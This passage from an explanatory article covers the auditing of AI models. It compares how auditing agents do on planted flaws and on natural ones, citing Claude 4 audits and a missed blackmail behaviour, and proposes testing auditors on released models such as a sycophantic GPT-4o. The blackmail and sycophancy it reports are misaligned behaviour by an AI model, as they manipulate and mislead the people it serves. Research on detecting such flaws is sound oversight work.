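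There is less evidence about flaws that nobody planted. Anthropic used its auditing agents on Claude 4 before release, and they found several notable behaviours, including a tendency to drift into "spiritual bliss" in long conversations. Boyer reports that the investigator agent found harmful content in production models but missed subtler problems such as blackmail. In another project, Anthropic collected unexpected behaviours by sampling 30 replies to each prompt, then changed the prompts to find their causes. Predictors with interpretability tools did no better than one that saw only the transcript. The same kind of tool had seemed essential in Anthropic's first automated games, so success on planted flaws doesn't reliably carry over to natural ones.

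Marks had anticipated this problem. He called it "pretty scary" to rely entirely on models with planted flaws, and suggested testing auditors on models that companies had already released, scoring them by whether they found the flaws that later came to light. For instance, an auditor could examine the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew, without being told that it was sycophantic. This would test whether auditors can find real flaws before users do. But the test could score only flaws that somebody eventually noticed, so an auditor could get a perfect score and still miss those that nobody has found.
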